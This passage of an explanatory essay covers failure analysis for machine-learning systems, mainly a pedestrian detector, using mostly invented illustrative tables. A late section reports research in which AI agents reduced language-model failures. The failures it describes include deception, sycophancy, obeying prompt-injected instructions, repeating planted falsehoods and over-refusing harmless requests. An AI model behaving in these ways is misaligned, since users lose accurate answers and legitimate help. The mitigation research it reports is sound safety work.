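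That 95% is hard to interpret. A developer could raise it further just by dividing the states again, and a model may work perfectly well at a slightly different tilt. Pal and colleagues also calculated their results from the observed frequencies, which give a state with no examples a probability of zero, so the figure leaves out the unseen part. The samples in the public dataset they used were far from independent, since they came from two people, in five-second windows that each overlapped the next by half. The basic idea is still useful for an FMEA, as is their suggestion to weight each state by the harm it could do. In the plain 5% for the pedestrian detector, missing a person on the pavement counts the same as missing one in front of the car.

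It also takes far fewer examples to find every broad row than every narrow one for groups of language models working together. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 broader categories and 26 detailed labels, then checked how many of these appeared in smaller random samples. Fifty runs were enough to find all the broader categories but only 80.8% of the detailed labels. With 500 runs the share was 95.4%, and with 2,000 it was 99.2%. The last labels to appear were very rare, such as misreading a tool's output. These percentages are shares of the labels found in the full set, so they must reach 100% at 3,211 runs and can't show whether another run would have needed a new label.

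#### Rare events on the road

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a driving-safety paper, Gansch and Adee (2023) of the car supplier Bosch call this kind of ignorance "ontological" uncertainty, meaning that the model is incomplete. They distinguish it from not knowing the right values for things the model already includes. A Good–Turing estimate would quantify one part of ontological uncertainty. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* already counts how often each scenario class occurs in recorded drives, so a team using it could read off the number of classes that occur only once.

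*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) considers the approach of ISO 21448, in which developers keep finding triggering conditions and fixing the weaknesses behind them. If these conditions have a heavy tail, with very many kinds that are each very rare, finding enough of them could be too expensive. The number of conditions seen only once would then grow almost as fast as the number of failures, so the estimate would hardly fall however long the cars drove. The developers would at least have a measurable warning, which 100% coverage of their own list could never provide.

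### 480 failures, 590 entries

Completeness would be easier to achieve if rows could overlap freely, and conditions usually do. Here are the same invented failures sorted by darkness and occlusion:

| Condition | Appearances | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2,000 | 260 | 13.0% |
| Occluded | 1,500 | 240 | 16.0% |
| Both night and occluded | 300 | 110 | 36.7% |
| Neither | 6,800 | 90 | 1.3% |
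| All appearances | 10,000 | 480 | 4.8% |

If the FMEA has rows for "night", "occluded" and "neither", their failures add up to 260 + 240 + 90 = 590. The 110 people who were both in the dark and partly hidden count twice. A manager who adds up the rows will think the detector fails on 5.9% of appearances when it fails on 4.8%.

The team can prevent this by making the rows exclusive. "Night only" then has 150 failures in 1,700 appearances (8.8%), "occluded only" has 130 in 1,200 (10.8%), and the failures in these two rows, "both" and "neither" add up to 480. The exclusive rows also show that the failure rate for darkness and occlusion combined is almost twice the sum of the rates for each alone, which the original three rows did not show.

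Each added condition doubles the number of exclusive rows, so 20 conditions again require 1,048,576 rows. For all but short lists, it is more sensible to let the rows overlap and report a rate for each, without adding the rates together.

### When two changes cure the same failure

To count failures by cause, the engineers retrain the detector in three ways. One version no longer relies on the crossing stripes in the background, another has had more night scenes in its training data, and the third combines both changes. They run all three on the 480 failures. Leaving aside any new failures that retraining introduces, the results are:

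| What cures the failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| Only removing the reliance on stripes | 90 |
| Only adding night data | 110 |
| Either change alone | 90 |
| Both changes together, but neither alone | 40 |
| Neither change, even together | 150 |

Removing the reliance on stripes fixes 90 + 90 = 180 failures, or 37.5%. Adding night data fixes 110 + 90 = 200, or 41.7%. Another 150, or 31.3%, remain whatever the team does. These shares add up to 110%.

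The total is too high because some failures involve both weaknesses, a problem epidemiologists have long understood. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a disease as the result of several causes acting together, so that blocking any one of them prevents the case. In the same way, the 90 failures in the third line of the table happened because the detector needed the stripes *and* had seen too few people in the dark. Fixing either weakness would have prevented these failures, so they count in both shares. In the 40 failures in the fourth line, each weakness was enough to cause the miss by itself. Fixing only one would not have prevented these failures, so they count in neither share. The total is therefore too high by 90 − 40 = 50.

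Rothman and Greenland use hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years:

| | Doesn't drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

If the differences are causal, people who both smoke and drink would have 3 cases instead of 12 if they had never smoked, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Without alcohol they would have 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. These shares add up to 142%, and with more causes the sum has no upper limit.

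They also recall a dispute from the 1970s, when US government scientists estimated that up to 40% of cancer was due to workplace exposures. Some critics subtracted the shares for smoking, diet and alcohol from 100% and argued that much less than 40% was left. That reasoning assumes that each case has a single cause. An engineer would make the same mistake if she subtracted 37.5% and 41.7% from 100% and concluded that unknown causes explain only 20.8% of the failures. In fact, 31.3% remain after both changes.

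Some methods make the shares add up. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns weights to whole classes of causal mechanisms instead of single causes, and these weights sum to 100%. The five lines in the table of cures follow a similar principle. But the number of lines grows with each cause the team investigates, as the number of exclusive rows did with each condition, and each new line needs another retrained detector.

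#### A share of blame needs a remedy behind it

The usual formula for such shares, the *attributable fraction*, compares the overall risk with the risk among people without the exposure. For darkness, the detector fails on 220 of 8,000 appearances by day, or 2.75%, so

attributable fraction = (4.8% − 2.75%) / 4.8% = 43%.

That is less than the 54% of failures that happen at night, because the detector would have missed some of those people in daylight too.

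The 43% is the share of failures that would disappear if the risk at night suddenly fell to the daytime level and nothing else changed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, objects to reading such a figure as the share that better night vision would fix. The figure has a practical meaning only if somebody can name a measure that would lower the risk in this way. Nobody can abolish night, but adding night data to the training set is a real measure, and in the invented results it fixes 42% of the failures. That this is close to 43% is luck, because new night scenes could leave many dark cases unsolved and still help the detector with people in dark clothes at noon.

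A report that gives the share of failures due to a cause should also name the change used to measure that share. "Reliance on stripes causes 37.5% of failures" summarizes the result of one retraining run on one set of failures. A different way of removing the reliance might have fixed 120 or 250 of them.

### Splitting a row can move it down the list

A team can make a problem look bigger or smaller by redefining the condition, without changing the detector. In an extreme example from medicine, Levine shows that researchers could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over 15 years old. A broader definition includes a larger share of the cases as long as the people it adds have a higher risk than the rest, but the risk among those it covers usually falls. Similarly, if the engineers merge "night" and "occluded" into "difficult to see", the merged row has 390 failures, 81% of the total,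 but its failure rate is 12.2%, lower than for either condition before the merger.

Splitting has the opposite effect, and this can change which row gets attention first. Suppose the team gives an occurrence score of 8 to a row with 200 or more failures in 10,000 appearances, 7 to a row with 100 to 199, and 6 to a row with 50 to 99. It then divides "missed pedestrian" into four exclusive conditions and keeps the same severity and detection scores. These figures are invented too:

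| Row | Failures | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the split** | | | | | |
| Missed pedestrian | 340 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 360 |
| Wrong class | 90 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| **After the split** | | | | | |
| Wrong class | 90 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| Missed, night only | 110 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| Missed, occluded only | 95 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 270 |
| Missed, both | 80 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 270 |
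| Missed, neither | 55 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 270 |

Before the split, the team would work on missed pedestrians first. Afterwards it would start with people the detector mistakes for cyclists, although the detector still misses 340 people and misclassifies 90. Adding the four products doesn't help either, because their sum, 1,125, is more than three times the original 360.

Part of the problem comes from multiplying the scores. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on earlier criticism, point out that the three scores are only rankings, so their product has no sound mathematical meaning. The effect of changing one score by a point also depends on the other two. In their example, raising a severity of 3 by one point adds 64 to the product when the other scores are both 8, but raising a severity of 8 by one point adds only 24 when the others are 3 and 8. In the split table, each one-point drop in occurrence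 lowers the product for a missed pedestrian by 9 × 5 = 45. The action priority ratings that have replaced the product still use an occurrence score, so a split can lower them too.

A team can decide how detailed its rows should be before anyone scores them, and compare totals for groups of rows when it sets priorities. The three scores that Mercolli and colleagues gave to one faulty prediction need the same precautions.

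Different people can also produce different rows and scores from the same facts. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a British radiotherapy centre where one person listed 34 failure modes in lung cancer treatment and sent them to colleagues for scoring. For half of the modes, the individual scores for severity, occurrence or detectability differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. After a meeting, the group settled on common scores, removed two modes and added four.

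### Would two people choose the same row?

If two people who work separately keep filing the same failure under different rows, the rows aren't distinct enough to count anything. Researchers often measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters for rare labels. Suppose two engineers each blame crossing stripes for a tenth of the failures. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, which sounds impressive, κ is only 0.5.

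Cemri and colleagues reported a much higher κ, 0.88, for MAST, their 2025 taxonomy of failures in systems of several cooperating language models. MAST is one of the best-known failure lists for language models and has 14 failure modes in three categories: faults in the system's design or specification, poor coordination between the models, and missing or inadequate checks of the result. Three annotators reached this κ by independently labelling 15 records of such systems at work.

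This is good evidence that trained people can apply the definitions consistently. It is weaker evidence for any single row, because with 15 records and 14 failure modes, some modes can have come up only a few times, if at all. It also doesn't show that the rows are exclusive, because two annotators who give a record the same two labels agree perfectly, yet the record is counted twice.

Later use of MAST shows how large this overlap can be. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) had a language model apply the 14 definitions to conversations between agents. It marked 88.2% of the conversations with a design or specification failure, 67.8% with a coordination failure and 58.8% with a checking failure. These percentages add up to 215%, so the average conversation fell into more than two of the three categories. For the detector, the rows "night",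 "occluded" and "neither" added up to only 123%. The paper compares each category before and after additional training, and overlap does not undermine that comparison. Coordination failures fell to 62.0% and checking failures to 53.5%, while design failures did not change. But the original percentages cannot show which category is responsible for most of the trouble.

Cemri and colleagues don't claim that MAST covers every possible failure, and others have since found one that fits it badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared MAST with three failures of agents that estimate probabilities. Two clearly matched one of its categories. In the third, the agents sought consensus and settled near a midpoint. No single entry matched this failure, although one about agents interpreting the same target differently came close.

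Agreement can be much lower when annotators must judge what was missing from a conversation. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly grounded their statements in what they knew, and reached a multi-annotator κ of 0.398. The paper separates this first stage from later ones, in which agents ask each other questions and combine the answers. Yet its examples include wrong counts stated without confirmation at the first stage, a failure to confirm the layout of walls at the second, and a status stated without confirmation at the third. These failures are similar enough that a careful expert could hesitate between the stages.

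Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't remove the disagreement. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three further models the same answers, correct solutions and definitions of failure, and the models still disagreed on the finer categories. About three quarters of the failures in that test were answers that looked plausible but were unusable and triggered no error message, so the models had little evidence besides the text.

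A program can sort the pedestrian detector's wrong outputs, and two runs on the same labels will always agree. Two engineers will sort failures under "night" the same way if the row gives a limit in lux, but without one they will probably disagree about failures at dusk. With internal causes, however, people can agree and still be wrong. If three engineers look at the same photographs and all blame the stripes, κ is high, but they may have chosen the stripes only because they are the most conspicuous thing in the picture.

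## Which remedies each kind of row suggests

The actions a team recommends in an FMEA table usually follow from how it worded the failure mode. The three rows for the missed pedestrian lead to very different work.

| Failure mode in the row | Likely remedies | What the team changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports no pedestrian where one is present | Lower the detection threshold; combine several images; add a second sensor; check outputs for plausibility | The software and sensors around the detector |
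| Performs poorly on partly hidden pedestrians at night | Keep the car off the road at night; watch for the condition and slow down; collect or synthesise night images | The operating domain or the training data |
| Treats crossing stripes as evidence of a pedestrian | Balance the training data; change the training objective; retrain part of the network | The detector itself |

Most remedies for the output error work while the car is driving, and most remedies for the internal cause are applied during design. Burton also draws this distinction.

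### Catching the miss outside the detector

A lower confidence threshold reduces missed detections but adds false ones, as Taylor and colleagues found for detection at night. In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) measured this trade-off on a golf cart with automatic braking. Their camera check is much simpler than a neural network, but its threshold works the same way.

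A radar finds possible obstacles, and the software ignores any that don't appear in three consecutive radar updates. It then takes the matching part of the camera image and calculates

d = pixels that lie on an edge / all pixels in that part of the image.

If d reaches the threshold, the camera confirms the obstacle and the cart can brake. An image region with a person in it has many more edges than one showing empty road. One of the researchers labelled 317 such regions, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. The counts below follow from the published rates.

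| Threshold | Obstacles missed | False confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | 143 |
| 0.025 | 1 | 80 |
| 0.050 | 28 | 27 |
| 0.080 | 29 | 24 |
| 0.100 | 34 | 24 |
| 0.150 | 85 | 5 |

Akula and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.025. Raising it to 0.080 would avoid 56 false confirmations but add 28 misses, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than twice as bad as a false confirmation. Lowering it to 0.010 would prevent the one remaining miss but add 63 false confirmations. So 0.025 is better than both alternatives if a miss is between 2 and 63 times as bad as a false confirmation, at least on this sample, but empty regions may be much more common on the road.

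The cart braked in all 33 staged tests with an obstacle in its way, including some in which people emerged from behind parked vehicles. It also braked in all three tests in which the objects stood beside its path.

The share of confirmed obstacles that were real fell from about 77% in daylight to 27% in the evening because the evening images contained fewer obstacles. Akula and colleagues blame street lights and reflections, but their published percentages imply that the check wrongly confirmed 38 of 78 empty regions in the evening (49%) and 42 of 80 in daylight (53%), so it was no worse after dark. A team that compares a threshold across conditions should look at how often the system raises an alarm when nothing is there.

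A second sensor reduces missed pedestrians only if it can trigger the brakes alone. Suppose the camera misses 13% of people at night and a radar independently misses 10%. If either can trigger the brakes, the car misses 0.13 × 0.10 = 1.3% of people. If both must agree, it misses 1 − 0.87 × 0.90 = 21.7%. The golf cart requires agreement, which reduces needless braking but can only add to the radar's misses.

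Combining several images involves a similar choice. Pai treats the number of images in which a network must find a sign as a safety setting of its own. Take a person the detector finds in half of the images, and a road sign it mistakes for a person in a tenth of them. If the images were independent, the results would be:

| Images required | Confirms the person | Confirms the road sign |
|---|---|---|
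| At least 6 of 12 | 61% | 0.05% |
| At least 3 of 12 | 98% | 11% |

Successive images are not independent, so the real gains would be smaller. There may be no gain for the man between the vans. If the detector never finds him, a tracker has nothing to carry forward to the next image. Likewise, a plausibility check that rejects nine-foot pedestrians removes false boxes but can't supply a missing one.

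When the team sets the threshold, it also has to decide which pedestrians to count. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual benchmark in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* because it covers only people at least 65% visible, which leaves out the man between the vans. One of the best detectors they list has a miss rate of 8.7% on this benchmark and 32.6% on less visible people. Both figures are averages over nine threshold settings, so neither is the miss rate at the setting a car would use.

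Feifel and colleagues want to focus on people within braking distance. For a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road, they calculate

distance = v · t + v² / (2μg) + 6 m ≈ 4 + 12 + 6 = 22 m,

where v is the speed, t the processing time of 0.4 seconds, μ the friction coefficient of 0.3 and g the acceleration due to gravity. The 6 metres allow for a safety margin and the length of the car in front of its rear axle. In their camera images, a person at that distance is about 190 pixels tall.

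They also sort false detections. A box of the wrong size on a real person matters less than a "ghost detection", which has nothing to do with any pedestrian. So a team could lower the threshold until ghost detections become too frequent, and worry less about other false boxes.

### Training for the night and losing the fog

The quickest remedy for a condition row is to avoid the condition. In the invented test with 10,000 pedestrian appearances, 260 of the 480 failures happened at night. Driving only by day would avoid more than half of the failures, even if nobody knew what caused them, but few people would want a city car that they couldn't use at night.

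The car can instead detect the condition and drive more carefully. Darkness is easy to detect because a light sensor can measure it, but occlusion is hard because the car would have to find the half-hidden person first. It can, however, recognise parked vans and slow down when it passes them.

The remaining option is to train the detector for the condition. Night scenes take time to collect, so a team might distort its existing images, a technique called *data augmentation*. Cameras produce noisier images in the dark, so adding random noise is an obvious choice.

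In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested the side effects of this choice. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and measured their accuracy on 15 kinds of distortion. They trained one classifier on ordinary images, another on images with random noise, and a third with AutoAugment, a mixture of many image changes that an earlier project had tuned for accuracy on ordinary photographs.

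| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Noise ("shot noise") | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 15 distortions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Training with noise raised accuracy on noisy images by almost 25 points and lowered it on low-contrast images by about as much. The average still improved, so a team that looked only at the average would have missed the drop. A person in dark clothes on an unlit street is a low-contrast object, so training with noise could hurt in the situation the team is trying to fix. This is a guess, since the experiment used classifiers, not detectors. But Yin and colleagues found a similar trade-off on ImageNet, a much larger collection, where accuracy rose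 from 44.9% to 69.6% on noisy images and fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on foggy ones.

They explain the trade-off by *spatial frequency*, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Noise has more of its energy in high frequencies, or fine detail, than natural images do. Fog and low contrast mainly change low frequencies, or broad areas of light and dark. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and depends more on the broad areas, which fog disturbs.

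That explanation is incomplete, because training with low-frequency noise can make a network less accurate in fog. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because most of the content of natural images is at those frequencies.

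AutoAugment did better than ordinary training on every distortion except pixelation, but it did worse on noise than noise training did. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) also favours diverse mixtures, AugMix in particular, over augmentation for a single distortion. A car maker with a "night" row should therefore train on varied images and test the new detector in fog and rain as well as in the dark.

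### Retraining only the last layer

A row about crossing stripes suggests changing the detector, though perhaps only slightly. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that networks that rely on a spurious feature have often learned the right features too.

Their evidence comes from Waterbirds, the dataset in which backgrounds mostly match the type of bird. A network trained on it had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A second network, trained on images in which background and bird always matched, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% with the usual backgrounds and about 94% with grey ones. Both networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

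The last layer of a classifier sets those weights. It computes a score for each class,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b,

where the f's are features that the earlier layers have extracted from the image and the w's and b are numbers learned in training. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). It has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze the rest.
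3. Train a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from each group.

For the third step, they used images the network had not seen in training, because reusing the training images worked less well. They repeated the step ten times with different balanced samples and averaged the weights.

| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
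| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair in photographs of celebrities | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Contradictory sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because they use the proportions of the training data, where the spurious feature helps. A car maker would see a similar drop on its old test set if most of the people in it stood on crossings.

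For the pedestrian detector, the balanced dataset would need equal numbers of images showing people on crossings, people away from crossings, empty streets with stripes and empty streets without them. The new layer takes minutes to train on one graphics processor. But retraining only the last layer can't add a feature that the earlier layers never learned. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added cues, such as a coloured border. Retraining the whole network on images with randomised cues gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, whereas retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%. The networks in the table had already learned from large general collections of images or text, which probably gave them better features to start with.

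### Fixing one cue and losing another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a dataset has several spurious features, as a street scene does, rather than the single one in Waterbirds. The title refers to an arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

They built a dataset called UrbanCars, in which a network has to classify cars as urban (such as sedans and hatchbacks) or country (such as trucks and vans). They pasted each car onto an urban or country background and put another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 0.95² = 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

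Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy on unusual images falls below the overall average, again using the training proportions. A gap of −15.3 means accuracy on those images is 15.3 points below that average.

| Training method | Cues it had labels for | Gap, unusual background | Gap, unusual object | Gap, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
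| Equal-sized groups | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| DFR | Background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Equal-sized groups | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| CutMix | None | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |

Group DRO changes the training objective so that the groups with the largest errors count most. "Equal-sized groups" means training on a subset with the same number of images from each group. CutMix, a general augmentation method, pastes a patch of one image into another.

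With labels for only one cue, background or object, each method reduced that cue's gap and widened the other's. Training on equal-sized groups with only object labels almost quadrupled the background gap. A fourth method that Li and colleagues tested, which also uses such labels, followed the same pattern. Labels for both cues reduced both gaps but lowered Group DRO's overall accuracy from 97.6% to 91.6%.

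Some methods try to work without cue labels by inferring the cue from a network early in its training. On UrbanCars, the inferred cue depended on how long the network had trained. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of test images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The methods that inferred the cue after one pass reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object, and the ones that inferred it after two passes did the reverse.

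Li and colleagues also found a cue in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark with the name of a carton factory or a contact there. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test image, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% overall but rose by 40 points on cartons. Even CLIP, trained on hundreds of millions of web images, gained 12 points or more on cartons.

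Remedies for other cues sometimes made the watermark problem worse. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures made it rely less on texture, but the gain on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. AugMix, which looked promising against distortions, raised it to 38. These differences are small, since ImageNet has only 50 test images per class and six points is three photographs. The figures from UrbanCars are much better evidence.

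Li and colleagues' remedy, *Last Layer Ensemble*, trains a separate last layer for each type of image change, such as a new background. Another classifier estimates which change is present in a test image and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the three gaps shrank to −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9, and overall accuracy was 96.7%. But engineers must know which cues to change. *MiMu* (2025), another method for several shortcuts at once, leaves unknown shortcuts and interactions between shortcuts as open problems.

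### Why another gap can widen

Three years later, Alavi reproduced the effect and offered an explanation for it. In a simplified model, every cue adds a fixed amount of evidence if it fits the right answer and subtracts the same amount if it doesn't:

margin = evidence from the object + cues that fit − cues that don't.

The network is right if the margin is above zero. In an invented example, the pedestrian detector gets 3 points of evidence from a person's shape, 2 from crossing stripes and 4 from a nearby kerb.

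| Person | With both cues | After removing the stripes' influence | After removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a crossing, near the kerb | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 |
| On a crossing, far from the kerb | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 |
| Off the crossing, near the kerb | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 |
| Off the crossing, far from the kerb | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 |

After the first remedy, the detector misses people in the middle of a wide crossing whom it used to find. It gives kerbs no more weight than before, but the stripes no longer make up for the missing kerb. It does slightly better on people far from both cues, though it still misses them.

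Alavi proves that in this model, removing the influence of more cues never worsens performance on the worst group, although it can worsen performance on individual groups. Results were similar on real photographs of birds with two cues, a background and a watermark. Removing the influence of the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing the influence of both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

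This fits Li and colleagues' results for methods with background labels, where the object gap widened but the gap for doubly unusual images shrank. It doesn't fit CutMix, which also widened that second gap, so some methods may really increase a network's reliance on a cue. A car maker should care about the distinction, but it should also care about people on wide crossings. If it reported only the worst group, it would not notice that the new detector misses them.

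Alavi's method, PEEL, changes suspected cues in the images and checks which changes affect the network's confidence. It then retrains the network to give the same answer before and after each change. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| DFR, with labels for the groups | 92.2% | 86.9% |
| PEEL, with exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% |
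| PEEL, with AI-generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% |

Exact edits are possible only because researchers assembled these images from separate parts. A car maker would need generated edits for its street scenes, and those were less effective. Only 14 to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background.

An edit can also change too much. In the experiment with two cues, Alavi deliberately included edits that replaced the bird but kept the old label. When only the background's influence was being removed, a 5% share of such edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. For the pedestrian detector, a tool that paints out the stripes might also remove a half-hidden person. The image would still be labeled "pedestrian", and the detector would learn to detect pedestrians on empty roads. PEEL therefore includes an audit of a sample of edits, and this audit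 rejected the bird swaps.

### What becomes possible with a measurable failure

Once a team can reliably score a failure, it can hand much of the search for a remedy to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this for ten language-model failures, including deception, following harmful requests and *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Most of these are output errors, though some definitions include a condition, such as pressure from the user.

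Five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a small open model and saw one another's results. The score for each benchmark b was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed(b) = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

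The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For deception, they beat the best proposal from experienced human researchers by 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

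The precautions in the scoring proved necessary. When the agents had only one benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it. With a single benchmark for harmful requests, the methods that scored best often made the model refuse harmless requests too, much as a car brakes for everything when its threshold is set too low.

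One of the agents' methods for addressing deception avoided a similar side effect. The small model repeated false statements when someone planted them in the text. The agent trained it on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the planted statement was true. A cruder remedy would teach the model to ignore all added text, including harmless instructions about format. An engineer uses similar reasoning when they paint out the stripes on a road and repaint a patch of plain road as a control.

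Chen and colleagues warn that a remedy for one failure can worsen another. When they applied the approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had an agent work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

The agents need someone to have defined and measured the failure, so they have nothing to improve when it is rare or unknown. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that on tasks people can't easily check, automated research may look convincing and still contain errors that nobody notices. A car maker could probably automate the search for a detector that relies less on stripes, since it can measure the effect of painting them out, but it could not do this for cues it hasn't discovered.

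### Testing a remedy against the other two rows

A remedy for one row can look successful by that row's own measure and fail by another. The team should therefore measure every remedy in all three ways, on the same people and scenes before and after the change. Here is how three remedies for the pedestrian detector might compare, with invented figures:

| Measure | Before | Lower threshold | More night images | More people away from crossings |
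|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output error** | | | | |
| Pedestrians missed, of 10,000 | 340 | 250 | 230 | 260 |
| False detections per 1,000 images | 5 | 40 | 6 | 5 |
| **Input condition** | | | | |
| Half-hidden people missed at night, of 300 | 80 | 60 | 35 | 55 |
| People missed in fog | 8% | 6% | 15% | 8% |
| **Internal cause** | | | | |
| Extra misses per 100 people without stripes | 31 | 26 | 34 | 3 |
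| Extra misses per 100 people without a kerb | 4 | 4 | 5 | 19 |

The last two lines come from painting the cue out of nighttime images of half-hidden people and subtracting the effect of a control edit.

A team with only the output row would see three successful remedies and might choose the night images, which prevent the most misses. It would not learn that fog has become a problem or that the detector now relies slightly more on stripes, which could easily happen if most people in the new night images were on crossings. If the team lowered the threshold instead, the reliance on stripes would remain, and many of the new false detections might be on empty crossings.

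A team with only the condition row would stop once the detector did well enough at night. If the night tests took place mainly at crossings, the team would know little about how well the detector finds people elsewhere. A team with only the cause row would be satisfied with the detector that hardly relies on stripes, although it still misses 55 of the 300 half-hidden people at night and has begun to rely on kerbs.

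The team can easily measure again for the conditions on its list. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) repeats its measurements at four confidence thresholds for pedestrians in different poses and with different body parts hidden. A table of miss rates for each group and threshold would show whether a lower threshold helps half-hidden people as much as fully visible ones.

Cues are harder to cover. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests can confirm that a model avoids particular known shortcuts, but not that it now uses meaningful features. The kerb appears in the invented table only because someone thought to test it. So after each retraining, the team should also look for patterns in the new detector's misses, which is how it first found the stripes.

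Some misses will remain after every retraining. In the earlier example, 150 of the 480 failures persisted even after the engineers had both removed the reliance on stripes and added night data. Until someone finds out what causes those, the car needs protection that doesn't depend on the cause, such as a radar that can trigger the brakes on its own or a lower speed past parked vans.
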